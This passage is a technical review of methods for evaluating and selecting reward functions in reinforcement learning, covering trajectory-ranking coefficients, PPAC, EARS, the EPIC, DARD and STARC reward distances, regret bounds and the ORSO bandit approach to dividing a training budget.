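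To see how many recordings are enough, they scored 54 reward functions for the grid with food and water on small sets of trajectories and compared the scores with those from a set of 1,200. The Kendall correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. With 12, it varied considerably between random sets (standard deviation 0.11). Twelve recordings are therefore enough to find a reward that is badly wrong, but choosing between close candidates takes 25 or more. The grid has few kinds of behaviour to tell apart, so a robot arm or a car would probably need larger sets.

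### Do people choose better rewards with the coefficient?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the same grid. The better function in each pair was the one under which agents reached higher task scores. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the two rankings as well. They also reported less mental effort.

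However, the choices were easier than those in a real search. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function had final scores below 2, while those trained on the better one scored between about 30 and 52. The best possible policy averages about 96. The expert ranking also came directly from the task score, so it had none of the errors a person might make. The study is good evidence that the coefficient helps people avoid rewards that fail, but weak evidence that it helps them choose between two that work.

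In a later, harder study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. One of the researchers served as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. The participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted. All of them could see the returns of both clips under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

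Agents trained on the final weights from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without it. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Agents trained on the simulator's built-in reward landed every time.

The coefficient's savings are clearer. Participants with the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it. Each revision took only as long as the participant needed to think about it, whereas a training run after every change would have stretched the process to days or weeks.

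Since people still needed so many revisions, the same researchers also let an algorithm choose the weights. The coefficient counts pairs, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged, and gradient methods have no slope to follow. They replaced the count with a smooth version:

average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The tanh function maps the difference in returns to between −1 and 1, and a larger α makes the result more like a plain count. This method, trained on the 148 judged pairs, found weights that led to a 70% landing rate, about the same as people achieved with the coefficient.

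The smooth version has the same limitation as the count. As α grows, every reward that puts all the pairs in the right order provably reaches the same best value, so the formula gives no reason to prefer a reward that is easy to learn from over one that is nearly impossible to learn from.

### Ranking policies from bad to expert

A set of recordings with only two levels of quality can't distinguish a good reward from a slightly wrong one. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, address this by constructing policies of graded quality between the two levels. Their measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), starts from pairs of recordings that begin in the same state. They assume the preferred recording in each pair comes from an expert and the rejected one from a weaker policy.

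From the expert's recordings, an imitation algorithm estimates how valuable each action is in each state if the expert takes over afterwards. A second network learns to copy the weaker policy and forms the bottom of the ladder. Each higher rung comes from this update:

next policy(a | s) ∝ current policy(a | s) × exp(Â(s, a) / α)

Here Â(s, a) is how much more valuable action a is than the current policy's average choice in state s, and α controls the step size. Each update makes good actions more likely, until the policy matches the expert. Wang and colleagues prove that every exact update gives a better policy than the last, so the order of the policies in the ladder is known without a reference reward or further human judgements.

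To test a candidate, they run each policy from the recorded starting states, score the attempts with the candidate and rank the policies by average return. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of the ladder, averaged over the starting states. Without ties, it is

1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. With five policies, a candidate that swaps the top two scores 0.9. One that moves the expert from first to last and leaves the others in order scores 0.

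Wang and colleagues tested this on DoorKey, a grid in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They used five rewards whose ranking from best to worst was known in advance. Two of them added a bonus for an unrelated goal, such as visiting a particular grid square.

| Reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
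|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small distracting bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large distracting bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gave a perfect score even to a reward with a large distracting bonus, while PPAC scored that reward clearly lower. But the recordings explain much of this difference. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient had only expert and mid-level attempts to compare, so any reward that ranked the expert first got a perfect score. With recordings from every skill level, it would probably have separated the rewards too. The practical lesson is to include recordings from several skill levels. Policy checkpoints from an earlier training run are a convenient source, provided the designer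 checks that the policy improved from one to the next.

PPAC takes more compute than scoring stored recordings because it has to train the imitation policies and run them in the simulator, but it does this only once per task and can reuse the attempts for every later candidate. The larger obstacle is the need for an expert. Wang and colleagues got theirs by training an agent on the true reward, which a designer facing a new task doesn't have. Human demonstrations could replace the expert, but with only a few, the estimated action values become unreliable and the ladder may be out of order. Wang and colleagues describe a high score as a necessary sign of a good reward, and say this holds only for behaviour the recordings cover.

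### Learning from imagined trajectories

In some settings, such as pandemic response, even collecting recordings of bad policies is too slow or dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that needs no recordings because it learns a reward from preferences between hypothetical trajectories.

EARS begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They use a description of the task and of what the agent can observe to agree on a small set of measurable features, and they write each one as a Python function. For a policy that sets lockdown rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The models also guess the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over an episode.

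An imagined trajectory is a list of such totals, drawn at random from the guessed ranges. One might have few critical cases and a long, strict lockdown, while another might have more cases and looser rules. A person or a language model chooses the better of two, and EARS fits a weight to each feature so that the weighted sums agree with these choices. Some combinations could never occur, but a preference between them still helps determine the weights.

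To waste few questions, EARS draws many possible pairs of trajectories and looks for those where some weights consistent with all earlier answers favour one trajectory and other consistent weights favour the other. It then asks about the pair with the widest disagreement. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two target rewards for each. They compared it with asking a language model to write the whole reward directly. They measured success by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the learned reward and the target, calculated on 500 simulated trajectories that EARS never used to choose its questions.

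In the most realistic version, both methods received a written description that a careful stakeholder could provide, and a language model answered EARS's questions. For insulin dosing focused on health, EARS scored 0.85 and direct prompting 0.27. When the target put more weight on the cost of treatment, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. For a pandemic target that balanced critical cases against strict and unstable rules, they were 0.74 and 0.68. When the traffic target was simply the average speed of all vehicles, EARS scored 0.95 and direct prompting 0.94.

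EARS failed on the other traffic target, which combines speed with safe distances and gentle acceleration and drops to zero after a collision. EARS scored −0.03, no better than chance, while direct prompting scored 0.27. With a far more detailed description, EARS rose only to 0.20 and direct prompting fell to 0.17. EARS may have failed partly because a reward that drops to zero after one event is hard to express as a weighted sum.

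Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran EARS with 2,000 preferences generated from the target reward, with some random errors. The scores were between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin targets. These scores are probably too favourable, because the target rewards apply to real steps in the simulator, so they had to fit a translation to imagined trajectories, and they fitted it on the same 500 trajectories they used for evaluation. The experiments with written descriptions don't have this problem.

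EARS depends heavily on the choice of features. When it generated imagined trajectories directly from the raw observations, which consist of 312 numbers in the pandemic simulation, its scores on the two pandemic targets fell from 0.73 to −0.42 and from 0.94 to −0.05. Most of those numbers are irrelevant to what people want, and EARS wasted its questions on them. With well-chosen features, it needed no more preferences than methods that learn from real recordings.

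No people took part in these experiments, so it is still unknown whether a doctor or a traffic planner could give sensible answers about situations that may be impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also did not train policies on the learned rewards, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. They write that they aim to learn rewards that match the target, rather than rewards that can train policies.

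## Measuring the distance to a reference reward

A designer sometimes has a trusted reward function and wants to know whether another one is equivalent to it. The trusted reward might read exact object positions from a simulator, while the new one has to work from camera images on a real robot. Or the trusted reward might consist of human scores for thousands of individual steps, and the new one might be a neural network trained to predict those scores. The designer can then compare the two functions directly, without training a policy on either. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, considers distance measures particularly suitable for this kind of offline evaluation. For a new task with no trusted reward, the designer has to rank recorded trajectories instead.

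Comparing raw reward values doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the values but not the agent's preferences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two rewards can also be almost equal at every step but rank policies in opposite orders, for example when the same reward is multiplied by a tiny positive number in one case and an equally tiny negative number in the other. A useful distance has to ignore changes that don't affect which policy is best, and the most important of these is potential-based shaping.

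### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

As with the recorded trajectories, the added terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential of a state, cancel along a trajectory that never ends and leave only −Φ(s₀). This shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

The same result holds for single decisions. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) restates Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem that shaping lowers the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards by Φ(s). That amount is the same for every action, so shaping doesn't change which action is best.

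Shaping could have prevented the hovering problem in the button task. The faulty reward gave up to 5 points per step for keeping the hand close to the button. The designer could instead use closeness as a potential that rises from 0 far away to 5 at the button. Moving to the button would then earn about 5 points in total, and each step of hovering there would earn 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, so the arm could no longer collect points by waiting.

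When episodes end, the guarantee requires a potential of zero in every terminal state, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The arm then loses its 5 points when it presses the button but keeps the bonus of 100. For episodes of fixed length without discounting, *EvIL* (2024) sets the potential after the last step to that of the starting state, so the additions cancel.

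Any added term other than shaping changes the best policy for some reward in some environment. A distance meant to hold across environments must therefore ignore only shaping and positive scaling. Shaping includes adding a constant to every reward when γ is below 1.

### How EPIC removes shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward into a standard form without shaping:

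C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a sample, and A is a random action. The first average estimates the typical reward for leaving s′, and the second estimates the typical reward for leaving s. The third is the same for every transition and only centres the result.

To see why shaping disappears, take a reward that consists of nothing else, and let m be the average potential in the sample. The four parts of the formula become:

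- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), from the reward itself
- γ²m − γΦ(s′), from the average for leaving s′
- −γm + Φ(s), from the average for leaving s
- −γ²m + γm, from the centring term

They add up to zero, whatever the potential. Since the formula is linear, shaping added to any other reward disappears in the same way.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a set of transitions and turns it into the Pearson distance:

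D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. A correlation of 0.92 gives a distance of √0.04, or 0.2. Unrelated rewards have a correlation of 0 and a distance of about 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. The distance doesn't change linearly with correlation. A distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98, but a distance of 0.45 means a correlation of only about 0.6.

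For a reward that depends only on the current state, the formula simplifies to γ times the reward of the next state, minus a constant. The EPIC distance between two such rewards is based on the plain correlation of their values over the states in the sample. This makes the distance easy to calculate by hand and shows that EPIC weights every sampled step equally, whether or not the step matters for the task.

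EPIC takes little compute because it runs only the reward code. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons among five rewards for a simple task, moving a point along a line. A quick version with 4,096 samples for each stage took 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. They estimated that training policies with PPO would take over four hours, based on three seeds for each reward and about 16 minutes per run. A more precise version of EPIC used a billion reward calculations and took just under two hours.

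### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose a designer trains on a candidate instead of the reference. The regret is the return lost under the reference by using the candidate's best policy in place of the reference's own. Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is a measure of the reference reward's overall size and D is the EPIC distance. K describes how well the sample covers the two best policies. Every transition they make, at any time step, must be at least 1/K as common in the sample as it is under those policies. If the sample omits one of these transitions altogether, no K satisfies the condition and the theorem gives no bound.

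The bound is loose. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the size is 1 and coverage is perfect, so that K is 1. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so regret can never exceed 200. A distance of 0.2 gives a bound of 320, which is uninformative because it is above that maximum. The bound drops below 200 only when the distance is below 0.125, which means a correlation above about 0.97, and with realistic coverage the distance must be far smaller. The theorem does prove that regret falls to zero as the distance does, provided the coverage holds. It assumes finite sets of states and actions, though Gleave and colleagues extend it to continuous ones under a smoothness condition.

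In experiments on a small grid, EPIC gave a distance of zero between a sparse reward and a shaped, rescaled version that looked completely different. It gave 0.27 between two rewards that share a best policy when movement is reliable but not when the agent sometimes slips. Training in the reliable grid would not have revealed this difference.

The main test used PointMaze, in which a simulated point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in four ways, measured the distance of each from the true reward, and trained policies on them. Two of the rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They also wrote a reward called Mirage to make the measure fail. Mirage matches the true reward except near a false goal, where it is higher than at the real goal.

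| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from step-by-step scores | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

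The three distance columns differ only in who collected the transitions. This choice hardly matters for the learned rewards, which rank in the same order in every column. The distances also predicted which rewards would work in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But two of the learned rewards work and two fail, so the experiment shows that EPIC can tell working rewards from failing ones. It gives little evidence that a distance of 0.04 is better than one of 0.07.

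The measured distance can depend heavily on the sample, as it did for Mirage. Random actions rarely lead to the false goal and the expert never goes near it, so both samples gave Mirage a smaller distance than any learned reward. The mixture switched at random between expert and random actions, so it got past the wall and then wandered, and the distance rose to 0.40. A designer should collect transitions with such a mixture whenever a competent policy is available.

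### Impossible and missing transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so many of the transitions it uses could never happen. For example, a household robot might be in the kitchen at one moment and the bedroom at the next. A hand-written reward function usually returns a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network trained on real transitions may return almost any value.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. It uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The model can be the simulator itself or a network trained on recordings. DARD changes the standard form to

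R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where the model now generates S′ from s, and S″ from s′. Shaping cancels as before. The last term still pairs states that may not follow each other, because S″ comes from s′ and not from S′, but the two are at least close together.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures on Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. In Bouncing Balls, a network trained to copy a shaped version of the true reward produced policies at least as good as the true reward did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.03 under DARD but 0.69 under EPIC, about the same as EPIC's distance for an unrelated reward. In Reacher, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order, giving 0.18 to one whose policies earned 82 and 0.17 to one whose policies earned 33. DARD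 ranked them correctly, at 0.05 and 0.06, but those distances are too close to suggest that one reward's policies would earn less than half as much as the other's. The absolute values are therefore still a poor guide to how well the policies will perform.

DARD has its own weakness when time steps are short and the reward is smooth, as with a reward based on the distance to a goal. All transitions near a given state then earn almost the same reward. Because DARD compares each transition only with its neighbours, most of the differences it finds are noise in the learned reward. EPIC is probably the better choice for the many robot tasks that fit this description, and for rewards written as ordinary code.

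Another problem arises when the trusted reward exists only as recorded scores, such as human labels on a limited set of steps. Computing the standard form then requires values that nobody has recorded. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates the effect with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere plus random shaping, for which the standard form should always be zero. With a third of the transitions missing, its standard deviation over 1,000 trials was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36. The paper's own measure, SRRD, adds averages that rely mostly on transitions likely to be in the recordings, and it did better than EPIC and DARD on sparse data. The problem doesn't arise if the designer can run both reward functions on any input.

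### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues found two gaps in EPIC's guarantees. First, the bound compares regret with the size of the reward function, but the comparison that matters is with the difference in return between the best and worst policies. A reward function can contain large numbers that mostly cancel, so that all policies earn nearly the same return. Regret could then be small compared with the reward's size and still be most of that difference. Second, they proved that EPIC can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, so a large distance doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

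Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Besides shaping, these ignore any change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average. For instance, an action that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability is worth the same as one that always pays 5. The simplest version picks a fixed policy π, such as random actions, and uses

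c(R)(s, a) = average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the return that π earns from state s under R. In other words, each reward becomes a table of how much better or worse every action is than following π. STARC then rescales the two tables to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

For finite environments, Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. If the candidate ranks one policy above another, switching to the higher-ranked policy lowers the return under the reference by at most a constant times the distance times the reference's full range of returns. This bound holds for any pair of policies, which is useful because training rarely reaches the best one. They also prove a lower bound: if the distance is large, the switch causes a correspondingly large loss for some pair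 of policies. However, training may never produce that pair, and the theorems don't provide practical values for the constants.

In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC measure. This gain is modest, and harder to obtain on a robot. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm task, STARC's estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for its opposite. The distance for the shaped copy should have been zero. The three estimates were in the right order, so the measure can still rank candidates, but a single value is hard to interpret.

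STARC also has to estimate V for every candidate. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this iterative calculation can take as much computation as learning a policy, which these measures should avoid. The objection is strongest for large environments. But because π never changes, the designer can reuse the same recordings for all candidates and needs no new simulator steps.

### Rewards found by search

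In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reported EPIC distances for rewards from an actual search. The measurements cover four methods on ten Meta-World tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten searches for each. The methods were Eureka, RDA, CARD and one designed for the racing game Gran Turismo, which uses language models to compare videos of policies. After each of five rounds, the researchers measured the distance between that round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward.

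The rewards were close to the reference from the start. On Meta-World, the average distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo, the averages were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports larger distances, 0.47 to 0.54, for rewards learned from video on four Meta-World tasks, although with different samples.

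Further rounds generally did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, the average distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA. It fell only for CARD, by 0.10, mainly because CARD's first rewards on two tasks were little better than random.

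Distance also did not predict the task score. The correlation between the two was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, but would be clearly negative if closer rewards trained better policies. On single tasks, the correlation reached 0.4 in either direction.

The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the PointMaze results. EPIC compares the best possible behaviour under two rewards, while the task score depends on what the agent manages to learn. The EPIC distance between a success flag and a well-shaped version of it is zero, even if an agent learns quickly from the shaped version and never from the flag. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) similarly notes, in discussing shaping, that choices such as how the agent explores often keep it from reaching the best policy in reasonable time. In PointMaze, PPO learned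 the task easily from the true reward, so a bad result usually meant a bad reward. BIRD deliberately uses a modest PPO setup on Meta-World and MuJoCo, so ease of learning matters more there. Retraining the same candidates with a stronger algorithm would test this explanation, because the correlation should become more negative if it is right.

The candidates were also much more alike than those in PointMaze, where distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.93. BIRD measured only the best reward of each round, so complete failures, such as the button-pressing reward that never produced a press, were usually excluded before the comparison. A measure that separates good rewards from terrible ones can easily fail to rank the good ones. This probably explains much of the Meta-World result, where scores were also often near the maximum. It explains less of the MuJoCo result, where the distances were larger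 and varied more between methods.

The choice of transitions may also have hidden some differences. BIRD sampled 1,024 transitions from a competent policy, much like the expert sample that gave Mirage a distance of zero. Such a sample contains few of the states an untrained agent sees, where guidance matters most, and few of the states where an exploit might be. BIRD also used only 128 samples to remove shaping, compared with 4,096 in the quick version of EPIC, so the individual distances are noisier.

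There is also no strong reason to expect a good search to end at the reference. Singh and colleagues' grid experiment showed that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the designer's measure of success. References also have faults. On two HumanoidBench tasks, which were not part of the distance measurements, nine of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of the target return under the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable return. A reward at zero distance from that reference would have the same fault.

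EPIC therefore has a narrower use for designers. A distance near 0.7 is a good reason to inspect a reward that should match the reference. If the reward is meant to be an exact rewrite of the reference, any distance clearly above the sampling error is also a good reason to inspect it. But when the candidates all have distances around 0.2 or 0.3, a designer can't use the distance to choose which one to train on.

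### Small errors and large regret

A reward can match the reference almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible policy. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 states, and the reference is 1 in half of them and 0 in the other half. The candidate is identical except in one state, where it is 2 and the reference is 0. The correlation between the two is 0.9992, so the EPIC distance is 0.02. But if the agent can stay in that state, the best policy under the candidate is to go there and never leave, where the agent gets 2 per step under the candidate and 0 under the reference.

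The regret theorem still holds in this example, but K is about 10,000 because the best policy spends nearly all its time in a state that makes up one ten-thousandth of the sample. This makes the bound far too large to be useful.

Training makes such errors worse because it searches for high reward. For any two ways of scoring policies, the following inequality holds:

regret ≤ (how much the candidate underrates the reference's best policy) + (how much it overrates the policy it selects)

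An average over a sample gives little information about the second term, which concerns the one policy that training selects. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a similar tight bound and notes that even a single large overestimate can cause significant regret. Underestimates are less dangerous, because the candidate only has to be accurate on one good option.

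A high correlation on old data doesn't guarantee low regret, and it isn't strictly necessary either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies rewards whose correlation with the true reward is known only on the states that a base policy visits, and derives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves. For any positive correlation below 1, however small, there is an environment in which maximising this bound gives the best policy under the true reward.

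*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests estimating the correlation from a labelled subset when true scores are hard to obtain. Some of those labels are worth saving for the states the trained policy visits. In the example with 10,000 states, adding an equal number of states from the newly trained policy raises the distance from 0.02 to about 0.77. If a policy performs badly but the distance stays small on the states it visits, the learning algorithm is the more likely cause. If the distance rises sharply, the designer should look for the fault in the reward.

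## Dividing a training budget among candidates

Recorded trajectories and reward distances can reveal bad candidates, but they give little evidence of how easily an agent will learn from the rest. Finding that out requires training, though not every candidate needs a full run.

Suppose a designer has eight candidate rewards for the button-pressing arm and divides a full training run into 100 equal slices. Fully training all eight takes 800 slices. The designer could instead give each candidate ten slices, compare the task scores of the eight policies, and train only the highest-scoring one for the remaining ninety. That takes 80 + 90 = 170 slices, 79% fewer.

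### When learning curves cross

The shortcut works only if the leader after ten slices would also have been the best after 100. That may not hold, because two candidates' learning curves, which show how a policy's task score changes with training, can cross. Suppose reward A gives many points for being close to the button. The arm soon reaches the button and sometimes presses it by accident, but it gains little by pressing more often. Reward B gives points mostly for pressing, and the arm takes longer to learn from it.

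| Slices of training | Success under reward A | Success under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 25 | 55% | 40% |
| 40 | 58% | 65% |
| 100 | 60% | 95% |

A designer who compares the candidates after ten slices will choose A and end up with a policy that succeeds 60% of the time instead of 95%. The result won't reveal the mistake, because B was never trained long enough to overtake A. Comparing after 40 slices would lead the designer to choose B and would take 8 × 40 + 60 = 380 slices, still less than half of 800. But the designer doesn't know in advance where the curves cross, or whether they do.

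Some evidence suggests that short runs mislead real searches. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on each candidate reward for 3,000 epochs (rounds of data collection and learning) during the search, then retrained with the chosen reward for 20,000. With their full method, the reward that scored highest in the short runs was also the best in the long runs on all three tasks they checked. When they removed parts of the method, it often chose rewards that did well in the short runs but worse in the long ones. Crossing learning curves could explain this, but so could luck, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high.

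### How ORSO chooses what to train next

ORSO, short for Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization, has no fixed point of comparison. It decides after every slice which candidate to train next. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of candidate rewards. ORSO runs each one briefly with a random policy and discards any that crash or return infinite or undefined values.
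2. Each remaining candidate gets its own policy with random weights.
3. A selection rule picks one candidate, and PPO trains its policy for one slice, a hundredth of a full run. The policy continues from where it last stopped.
4. ORSO measures the policy's task score and updates the candidate's record.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until one candidate has had a full run, or until every candidate is far behind the best policy from earlier sets. GPT-4 then writes a new set, half by revising the best reward so far and half from scratch. All policies restart from random weights.
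6. When the budget runs out, ORSO returns the policy with the highest task score, along with its reward.

Writing half of each new set from scratch is a precaution in case the first set contains no good reward. A search that only revises the best reward in that set may keep refining a poor design.

Step 3 is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines while wasting as few coins as possible on the others. In the standard problem, each machine's average payout stays the same. Here every pull also trains a policy, so the payouts change, and a machine that pays badly at first may turn out to be the best. Zhang and colleagues tried five selection rules:

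| Rule | Candidate it trains next |
|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Each in turn until all have had five slices, then always the one with the highest average score |
| ε-greedy | The one with the highest average score 90% of the time, otherwise a random one |
| UCB | The one with the highest average score plus a bonus, which is larger for candidates with few slices |
| Exp3 | A random one, with better odds for candidates that have scored well |
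| D3RB | The one with the lowest estimated total regret |

Explore-then-commit is close to the shortcut in the worked example. Like ε-greedy and UCB, it averages a policy's scores over all its slices, so low scores from early training hold down a slow starter's average even after its policy has improved.

### Balancing regret with D3RB

D3RB stands for Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing. The regret of a slice is the gap between the best achievable task score and the policy's score after that slice. D3RB assumes that a candidate's total regret over n slices is at most d√n, where d is a number it keeps for each candidate, called the regret coefficient. The square root reflects the expectation that a policy which is learning loses less with each slice. All candidates start with the same small d, and D3RB always trains the one with the lowest value of

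φ = d√n

This keeps the estimated total regret of the candidates roughly equal, so candidates with a high d get fewer slices. After each slice, D3RB checks whether the d of the candidate it has just trained is too small to be believable:

s + d/√n + b < the highest value of (s − b) among all candidates

Here s is a candidate's average score over its n slices, and d/√n is the average regret that its coefficient allows. The margin for chance, b, equals c√(ln(K ln n / δ) / n), where K is the number of candidates, c is a constant and δ is the accepted risk that the margins are too small. If d is right, the left side is therefore an upper limit on the best achievable score. If some candidate's average score minus its margin exceeds that limit, d must be too small, and D3RB doubles it.

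Doubling d also doubles φ, so the candidate reaches the same φ with a quarter of the slices. Suppose the leader's coefficient never doubles and those of the other seven double twice. When the leader has had its 100 slices, each of the others has had about six, for a total of roughly 144. This is slightly fewer than the 170 in the worked example, and the designer doesn't have to choose when to compare the candidates.

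D3RB never drops a candidate completely, so a slow starter can still catch up, but that candidate may run out of time. Suppose reward B's coefficient doubles once because A is ahead. B has had only about 25 slices when A completes its run. B is still behind, at 40% against 60%, and ORSO replaces the whole set of candidates.

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on regret, but they rule out this case by assumption. They assume that one candidate dominates throughout: after any equal number of slices, its expected total score is at least as high as that of every other candidate, and its average score never falls. With high probability, its coefficient then never doubles, no other candidate gets more than one slice more than it does, and every candidate's total regret is at most

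6d∗√(n∗ + 1) + 5c√((n∗ + 1) ln(K ln T / δ))

where n∗ is the number of slices the dominant candidate has had, d∗ is its true regret coefficient and T is the total number of slices. A candidate that never improves adds the same regret with every slice, so its share of the training can grow only about as fast as √n∗.

Rewards A and B break the assumption, since A's total is higher at first even though B is better in the end. An earlier bound by Dann, Gentile and Pacchiano, who introduced D3RB in 2024, doesn't need the assumption, but it grows with the square of the largest regret coefficient the best candidate has had, so it is weakest when the best candidate starts slowly. The designer has to judge from experience whether early scores on a task are a good guide.

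### Results in Isaac Gym

Zhang and colleagues compared ORSO with uniform training, which gives every candidate a full run, as Eureka does. They used six tasks in the Isaac Gym simulator, from balancing a pole on a cart to turning an object in a robot hand. They tested budgets equivalent to 5, 10 and 15 full runs on sets of 4, 8 and 16 candidates, with three seeds for each combination. At the largest budget, ORSO's average task score was 56% higher than uniform training's. With budgets of 10 runs or more, ORSO also beat the benchmark's human-written rewards on average.

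Part of this gain has other causes. Fifteen runs are not enough to train 16 candidates in full, so with the largest sets, uniform training never reached the point of revising a reward. Unlike the uniform baseline, ORSO also discarded broken code before training. The gap might be smaller with the 80 runs of a standard Eureka search.

ORSO on one GPU matched the human-written rewards in about the same time as uniform training on up to eight GPUs, according to estimates based on the time per PPO iteration. This would save a designer with one GPU a lot of time, but a designer with eight idle GPUs would not get the policy any sooner than with uniform training, because ORSO trains one candidate at a time. Zhang and colleagues leave a parallel version to future work.

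D3RB was the best selection rule on average, closely followed by Exp3. The three greedier rules did worse but still beat uniform training by a wide margin, so even a rule that takes a few lines of code provides much of the benefit. Sets of eight candidates worked best.

In a separate test on Ant, a task in which a four-legged body must run fast, Zhang and colleagues used fixed sets of 48 and 96 candidates and a budget of 15 runs, which is only about 16 slices per candidate in the larger set. D3RB consistently found a good reward. The greedier rules depended more on luck and on average did not beat the human-written reward, while Exp3 and uniform training spread the budget too thinly. Zhang and colleagues then fully trained policies on all 96 rewards, with five seeds for each. The scores ranged from 0 to 10.24, with a median of about 5.2, and D3RB's choices included the rewards that ranked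 first, fifth and eighth.

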